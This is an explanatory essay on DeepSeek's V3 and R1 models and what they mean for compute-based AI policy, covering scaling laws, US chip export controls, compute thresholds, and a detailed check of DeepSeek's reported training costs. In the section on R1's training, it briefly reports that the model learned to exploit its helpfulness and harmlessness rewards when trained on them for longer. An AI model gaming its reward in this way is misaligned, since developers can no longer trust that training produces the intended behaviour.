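# DeepSeek and the assumptions behind compute-based AI policy

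## Why compute became the basis of AI policy

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model with a reported training cost of about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering, and published R1's parameters for anyone to download. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) reported that on tests of science, mathematics and programming, R1 matched or came close to o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had shown in September 2024. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. That day, shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, fell 17 percent in a wide sell-off of technology shares.

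R1 became a policy matter because of its timing. A week before its release, the US Commerce Department had published its widest limits yet on who may buy advanced AI chips, and lawmakers in Washington and Brussels had already used the amount of computation used to train a model to decide whether it needed oversight. Commentators asked whether large quantities of chips still mattered if a company under chip restrictions could come close to the American leaders for a few million dollars. The answer depends a good deal on what the people who wrote and defended these rules had assumed.

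### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers train a language model by feeding it a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. Training compute therefore grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but users ask for so many answers that inference takes up most AI compute.

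*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through compute. It starts with the growth in compute used to train notable models, which has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more on chips.

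They spent it because the returns were predictable. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, data and parameters that went into it. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Loss tends to follow a power law in compute:

L = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−a)

C is the training compute, L₀ is the loss at some reference amount C₀, and the exponent a determines how steeply loss falls. If a = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. A hundred times the compute brings the loss to 0.79 of its starting value, and a thousand times brings it to 0.71. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The improvement is smooth enough for companies to plan budgets around, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute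 used for the one before, which few companies can keep paying for.

Such a curve holds only for a given model design and training method. A better method moves the curve, so that the same loss needs less compute, and Sastry and colleagues point out that some improvements also make it steeper. Loss also doesn't directly measure what people care about, which is what a model can do. It can fall smoothly while a particular skill, such as getting a sum exactly right, improves suddenly, although researchers dispute how much of that suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Scaling laws thus suggest that more compute generally yields a more capable model, other things being equal, but they are a poor guide to what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do.

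### Why governments chose chips

Models also depend on data and algorithms, and on the skilled people who produce both. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute stands out because governments can control it, and they give four reasons why.

Large-scale compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, closely connected chips, usually in one large building with its own power supply and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that American laboratories used most widely at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and read their speed from a specification sheet. Very few firms can supply it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes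 the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia holds over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chip design.

Algorithms have almost none of these properties. Once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Writing about R1, Ball said that the technique that teaches a model to reason is a piece of knowledge, and that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized." Chip controls can reduce the number of experiments a Chinese laboratory runs, but they don't stop its researchers from coming up with good ideas.

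Sastry and colleagues had another reason for wanting to act during development. A trained model is a file that its developer can publish or a thief can steal, and a single copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Training is the last stage at which a powerful model needs so much hardware that it is hard to hide.

The paper acknowledges that compute-based policy has limits. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but cannot show whether it is training a language model or serving web pages. Small specialised systems may be dangerous even if they use little compute. The first problem of "feasibility and efficacy" that the paper lists is algorithmic progress.

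### Chip export controls up to January 2025

The American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and announced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse most applications. The bureau justified the controls by citing the chips' use in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speeding up military decisions, and surveilling citizens. It also cited China's declared aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. To keep China from making the chips itself, the same rule restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

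The rule counted a chip as advanced only if it met two thresholds. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters in training because thousands of chips must constantly share their results. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to reach 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip that met the processing threshold but not the data threshold could still be exported to China.

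Nvidia found the gap in the rule within months. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reconstructs what happened from interviews with officials and people in the industry. The drafters knew the rule would stop sales of the A100, then Nvidia's leading chip, and of its upcoming successor, the H100. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, and they assumed Nvidia would need years to design one that got around the two limits. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and sold them to China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way, with minor redesign.

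Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It revised the rule on 17 October 2023 to bar the A800 and H800 as well. The bureau's own account, as summarised in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, was that the first version had let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best available. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had much less processing power and fitted the new limits.

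| Chip | Design | Sale to China from October 2022 | Sale to China from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia's full-speed chip | Barred | Barred |
| H800 | H100 with slower connections to other chips | Allowed | Barred |
| H20 | Same generation, much less processing power | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on H800s. If so, the model relied on chips that could be legally exported to China during the year when the first rule was in force and its gap was still open. That makes it harder to use V3 to judge the controls as they stood by 2025.

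Two more measures followed before R1 appeared. On 2 December 2024 the bureau restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data. The restriction was aimed at China's own chip production. *Silent Saboteurs*, a Rhodium Group study of the assumptions behind American AI policy, describes Huawei's AI processors as wholly dependent on such memory from South Korea. It adds that Western newspapers had reported the plan six months in advance, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory.

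The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025. Earlier rules had dealt mainly with China and a small group of other countries, but this one applied export restrictions worldwide and relaxed them by tier. Eighteen close partners kept free access to American AI chips, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained effectively banned from buying them. All other countries could buy chips up to a cap and could exceed it only under strict conditions. The restrictions also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, and the framework required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Rhodium Group infers from this that one aim was to keep training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The Bureau gave exporters 120 days to comply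 with most of the rule. It later announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Compute thresholds

Export controls limit who can get chips. Compute thresholds use the amount of compute used to develop a model to determine whether its developer has additional obligations to the public, without restricting access to chips.

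The American version came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, if it could run continuously at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, coincidentally the day DeepSeek released R1.

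The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model does not pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. The Commission may also change the threshold as technology changes.

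A chip exactly at the processing limit of the October 2022 rule, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would perform about 4.3 × 10^17 operations in an hour. Ten thousand such chips would need 96 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than two and a half years to reach 10^26. An American developer could get there sooner by using more or faster chips, which a Chinese developer could not lawfully import.

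*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first to pass 10^25. The European threshold therefore covered the best model of the time. The American threshold was above every publicly known model because its drafters wanted it to cover the next generation.

Supporters knew that both numbers were rough guides. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities, and they expected direct capability tests to eventually allow better-targeted rules. They also warned that thresholds would need to change as algorithms and hardware improved, and that a cheap addition after training might greatly increase a model's abilities. R1, made by training V3 further, later appeared to support that last warning.

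### The access effect and the performance effect

People who defended compute-based policy expected the price of a given capability to fall. Fourteen months before R1, Pilz and colleagues opened their paper by describing how fast it was falling. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified 93 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the Pilz paper and the one that made the general case for governing compute.

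Their model is simple. An investment of i dollars buys a quantity of compute, which depends on the price of hardware. That compute yields a level of performance p, which depends on the efficiency of algorithms. If f_h stands for the first conversion and f_a for the second, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same amount of money buys more performance. This has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Actors who keep spending the same amount also get better models (the performance effect).

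If one company spends $100 million on training and another spends $10 million, a tenfold improvement in efficiency lets the smaller company build what only the larger one could build before. But the larger company can now train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. With the illustrative exponent used above, the larger company's loss is 11 percent lower than the smaller company's both before and after the improvement. Comparing the smaller company's new model with the larger company's old one therefore gives the false impression that the gap has closed.

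That makes a cheap model near the frontier much less surprising than it looked in January 2025, but the conclusion depends on three conditions that Pilz and colleagues describe. First, both companies must have the improvement. In practice the leaders may keep their discoveries secret, which widens the gap, and they have raised their spending faster than anyone else. Second, performance must still have room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have helped only those who were behind. If language models approached such a ceiling, laggards would catch up and the advantage of large compute would fade. Third, in the basic version of the analysis, each actor can use only what it has trained itself. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek did, others get the capability without paying for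 the training.

The policy advice was correspondingly cautious. The largest investors would usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, so overseeing them would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Pilz and colleagues advised governments to use that time to prepare defences, because the same capabilities would later spread to actors beyond the reach of any compute rule. They did not say how long this would take, although the length of the delay matters greatly for policy. Their curves are conceptual, with no measured slopes, so a lead of three months would fit them as well as a lead of three years.

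### Four assumptions

The rules in place in January 2025, and the arguments for them, rest on four assumptions that DeepSeek's models put to the test.

1. At any given date, the most capable models need the most compute. This allows for last year's best model to become cheap. It would fail if a developer with far less compute matched the best models of the same date, and went on doing so.

2. Denying chips to a rival slows it down. The export controls need this to hold for China's use of AI as a whole, including the number of people and military systems that its models can serve. A single good Chinese model is evidence on the point, though it cannot settle it.

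3. Training compute marks out the models that need oversight. A fixed threshold is useful only while few harmless models lie above it and few dangerous ones below.

4. Greater efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips. If developers answered a tenfold gain by buying a tenth of the hardware, large clusters would become rarer and harder to detect, and export controls would withhold from China something that it had largely ceased to need.

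## What DeepSeek built and what the $5.6 million paid for

Like other language models of its generation, V3 handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What stood out was how little chip time DeepSeek needed to train it. That time depends on how many operations the training run requires and how many each chip completes in a second:

GPU hours = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)

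A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the amount of computation needed for training and increased the amount each chip did per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes their methods in enough detail for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic.

### How V3 saved compute

V3 needs few operations per token because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. A conventional, or dense, model puts every token through all of its parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 matches the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Meta's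 Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model DeepSeek compared V3 with, is dense, so it uses eleven times as many parameters per token.

Fewer operations per token make training and inference cheaper, but all 671 billion parameters have to stay loaded in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. The smallest setup DeepSeek recommended for generating answers had 320 chips, and the company conceded that this could burden small teams. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware, describes a DeepSeek setup with 144 chips. V3 is therefore cheap to run mainly for operators with enough users to keep a large cluster busy.

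A mixture of experts, unlike a dense model, can also fail by sending most tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of each underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only the choice of experts, not the weight of their outputs.

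The gain in quality was modest. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 70.7 to 74.5, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. On much smaller models, a penalty calculated over a whole batch of text worked as well as the bias, which suggests the benefit came from letting individual passages use the experts unevenly. V3 also kept a very small penalty for extreme imbalance within a passage, so the report's phrase "auxiliary-loss-free" is slightly overstated.

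DeepSeek sped up training by running most of V3's multiplications in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles the speed of the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can force the software to scale down all the values around it, which makes them less precise. DeepSeek limited this problem by giving each small group of values its own scale, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, so after every 128 products the software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip. DeepSeek kept sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

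DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers to reach their experts and then return. Moving the data took about as long as the calculation, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other. The H800's slow connections made this worse. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's later paper on hardware, reports that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in one server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the export rules.

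DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the model from both ends of the chain of chips, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while the data for another are in transit. DeepSeek also sent each token to no more than four servers. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic, so 15 percent of the units did none of the model's arithmetic. Much of DeepSeek's most intricate engineering went into making up for the H800's slow connections.

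Compressed attention memory has little effect on training cost, although commentators often list it with the other savings. A model refers back to all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. To avoid recalculating them, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token. In a long conversation this store takes up a lot of chip memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs the rest when needed. The Huawei paper reports a reduction of up to 93.3 percent, presumably against a baseline that already stored less. Training doesn't need this store because the full text is already available and the model processes a whole passage at once.

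DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of just one. It added the second prediction to improve training, then found that it could also make the finished model faster. V3 can draft an extra token and keep it if it passes a check. About 85 to 90 percent of these tokens pass, which raises output to 1.8 times normal speed.

| Method | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
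|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer operations per token | Fewer operations per token, but the whole model must stay in memory |
| Load balancing by bias | Keeps chips evenly busy at little cost in quality | DeepSeek copies the busiest experts onto several chips instead |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Up to twice the speed, and less memory | Some gain in speed |
| Overlap of communication and calculation | Hides most of the waiting | Hides waiting while the model reads a prompt |
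| Compressed attention memory | Little | A much smaller store, so more users per chip |
| Predicting two tokens | Somewhat better results from the same text | 1.8 times the output speed |

The inference savings mattered more for R1, because a model that reasons at length before answering produces far more tokens. They also made R1 cheaper to train, since its training consisted largely of generating answers and scoring them.

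### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek printed its costs in a small table near the front of the V3 report:

| | Pre-training | Longer context | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU hours | 2,664,000 | 119,000 | 5,000 | 2,788,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU hour | $5.328 million | $0.238 million | $0.01 million | $5.576 million |

Pre-training is the long stage in which the model learns to predict text. On a cluster of 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days, for each trillion tokens. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 54 days. In two short phases, DeepSeek then extended the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. In post-training, DeepSeek turned the model into a usable assistant by training it on 1.5 million example answers and using some reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good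 answers.

The dollar figures are the GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on what it calls "our cluster", so there may be no bill for $5.576 million. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. GPU hours are better for comparing V3 with other models because they don't depend on rental prices.

### Checking the GPU hours

Outsiders can test the hours without access to DeepSeek's records. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For V3's pre-training that gives

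6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The 2.664 million GPU hours contain 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

The research institute Epoch AI gives the H800's rated speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The rating is twice as high for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about 35 percent of their 16-bit rating, or 17 percent of their 8-bit rating. Epoch AI calculated about 23 percent of the 8-bit rating because it assumed that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800, but DeepSeek's hardware paper shows that the company uses the faster one. When Epoch AI estimates what Chinese laboratories spend on training, it assumes that chips reach between 15 and 35 percent of their rated speed. All three figures for V3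 fall within that range.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not understate the hours alone. If the run had really taken twice as many hours, the chips would have reached less than 9 percent of their 8-bit rating, which would be surprisingly low for a team that had worked so hard to keep them busy. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters. The amount of training text is harder to verify, and if DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the hours in the same proportion, the calculated speed would be the same.

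Some people also doubted the total because V3 seemed too good to have been trained with so little compute. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train and scores well below V3, and it attributes the difference to V3's better design. That explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require DeepSeek to have used undisclosed chips.

### What the table leaves out

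DeepSeek wrote directly below its total that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." In an ablation experiment, researchers train two versions of a model that differ in one feature to see whether it helps. They usually do this on smaller models, but the costs add up.

The V3 report gives enough detail to estimate part of this. DeepSeek tested three features (the bias method, the second prediction and 8-bit arithmetic), each on a model with about 16 billion parameters and another with about 230 billion. It trained the smaller models on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger ones on between 540 and 900 billion. If each comparison took two fresh runs, the same rule of six operations gives a total of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute for V3's pre-training. This estimate covers only experiments that DeepSeek chose to publish.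 The report also mentions a failed experiment, in which training a 16-billion-parameter model broke down under a simpler 8-bit scheme.

V3 also took its two main design features from V2, an earlier DeepSeek model whose development cost isn't in the table. A price per GPU hour leaves out salaries as well, and the V3 report lists more than a hundred people under research and engineering alone. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version and repeat work during the final run, so the total includes almost no spending on mistakes.

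The table also almost certainly omits the cost of building an internal version of R1. DeepSeek released V3 before R1, but it used this internal version to write many of the mathematics and programming answers in V3's post-training data. The table allows 5,000 GPU hours for all post-training, and R1's own training later turned out to have taken about thirty times that. Similar data clearly helped when DeepSeek tried it on V2.5, an older model, whose score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2.

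The $5.576 million is still a credible price for repeating the final training run once the design is settled, the data are ready and the software works. DeepSeek needed a good deal more than that to build the model, as would a competitor starting from nothing.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek made its reasoning model by training V3 further. It started with the base model, which is V3 after pre-training but before it was trained as an assistant, and produced an experimental model called R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on both models, R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave it problems whose answers software could check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and programming tasks with tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer, regardless of how it got there, and another for setting out its reasoning and answer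 in the required format.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method, called group relative policy optimization, compared them with one another. If r is the reward for an answer, its advantage A is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones, with limits on how far it can change at each step. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, so training needs questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. The most common alternative, proximal policy optimization, also trains a second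 model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's method saves compute by not using a second model for this.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Longer answers made the model better at solving problems, but answering each user's question then took more compute, which a training budget doesn't include.

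R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did badly at tasks it wasn't trained on, like writing. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it made by having people and V3 rewrite R1-Zero's output. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This model wrote several answers to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model again on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the final 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them in longer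 training.

The computing time for this work became public only in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating the training data took a further 5,000 GPU hours.

| | R1-Zero | Training data | R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
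| Cost at $2 per GPU hour | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5 percent of the GPU hours for V3. Together, the two models took 2.935 million GPU hours, or $5.87 million at the assumed price. This figure also omits preparatory work. DeepSeek says it first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, but it doesn't give the hours for those experiments. Referees could judge whether the paper's account made sense, but peer review doesn't involve auditing a company's machines.

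The $294,000 bought so much because the base model was already good. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) of Britain's Alan Turing Institute report in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that researchers who tried similar methods two years earlier got much worse results and attribute the difference to the base model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only approaches that a model already tries sometimes. V3's pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data also included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denies adding them on purpose.

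### How the models compared at release

DeepSeek compared its models with three American ones: OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (December 2024 version). Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the scores show only where DeepSeek stood in January 2025.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
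|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

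V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was far better than both at mathematics, where training on answers written by R1 had helped it. It was worse than Claude at science and software repair, and worse than both at factual recall. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and software repair but trailed it in science and, by a wide margin, on factual questions. DeepSeek attributes V3's weak recall to its choice to devote more of the training text to Chinese knowledge, and V3 did beat both American models on a Chinese version of the same test.

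DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself, but it took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China. The two reasoning models may therefore have been tested under different conditions. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question, but it acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases and that scores on tests from before 2024 may therefore be inflated. Some outside evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

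### How the final run became the price of a frontier model

DeepSeek stated its exclusions on the same page as its costs, but most people saw the number without them. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, argues that the cost table played a key role in the fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January. He compares the table with remarks by the heads of two rival companies. Asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had cost more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that training a model cost $100 million at the time and that some models already in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Neither remark, as Lyons quotes it, separates the cost of the final run from the cost of the research around it, which DeepSeek's figure excluded.

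The mismatch soon appeared in more careful writing. Mercer and colleagues stated in early February 2025 that V3's $5.6 million was one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, a ratio they took from a blog post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They noted that some people doubted the figure and that one American executive believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in its audio essay *(Voiceover) DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, warned listeners not to judge the cost of frontier models by the price of the last training run.

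The same thing happened with a smaller number when DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, says in its text that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says that DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000". ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* opens by comparing the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion, and declares his claim "completely shot down". But this compares the last stage of one model's training, about 5 percent of the total training cost, with a forecast for models that nobody had yet built.

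When V3 came out, the programmer Simon Willison made a fairer comparison, between its 2.788 million GPU hours and the 30.84 million that Meta had reported for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about the same amount of text. At the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumed, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, eleven times as much as V3's.

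## Three readings of DeepSeek's success

In the last days of January 2025, commentators drew very different conclusions about policy from the same facts about V3 and R1. Some argued that the assumptions behind chip controls had failed. Others thought DeepSeek had followed an ordinary trend and that chips mattered more than before. A third group expected capabilities like R1's to spread under any policy, and valued the controls for the delay they might cause.

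Some held more than one of these views. Nvidia, for instance, argued both that the export controls had failed and that the world needed far more chips.

### The case that the compute assumptions failed

The clearest version of the argument is *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which Brookings, a Washington research institute, published on 29 January. It starts from the belief, common among American companies and policymakers, that a highly advanced model needs an enormous amount of computing. Companies that can buy all the chips they want have little pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't get ahead by buying more of the best chips, so they worked on training methods that needed fewer. On this account, the shortage caused by US export controls helped produce the methods in the V3 report, and the controls may have sped up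 the progress they were meant to slow. Brookings made this conclusion conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

Brookings also expected China to "inevitably" learn to make leading-edge chips. Chinese companies would then have plentiful computing power as well as the efficient methods they had developed without it. Brookings gave no date, but a month later Rhodium Group described how it might happen. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service chipmaking machines already in China, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make fairly advanced chips on older machines by repeating some of the steps. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, had reported that SMIC doubled the share of usable chips from 20 to 40 percent in a year on its line for Huawei's AI processors.

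Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gave technical evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the processing units on each H800 for traffic between chips. According to Thompson, Nvidia's standard programming system, CUDA, doesn't allow this, so the engineers had to write in PTX, a language much closer to the chip's own instructions. He thought this effort made sense only on a chip with slow connections. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Thompson inferred that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer of these optimisations.

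That is good evidence that the export rules shaped V3's design. Showing that they helped China takes a further step. Suppose the controls leave a laboratory with a fraction s of the chips it would otherwise have had, and the shortage leads its engineers to methods that get m times as much out of each chip. Compared with a world without controls, its effective compute changes by a factor of

s × m

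The controls backfire only if this is greater than 1. A laboratory with half the chips, for example, would need methods twice as good. Only methods that the engineers wouldn't have found without the controls count towards m. Much of the work on the H800's slow connections recovered speed lost to the export rules, whereas a mixture of experts saves compute on any chip. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to far larger stocks of hardware. Brookings did not estimate either number.

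ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* records a discussion in which some Chinese observers called American use of chips "too extravagant" but also suggested that DeepSeek might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 of them.

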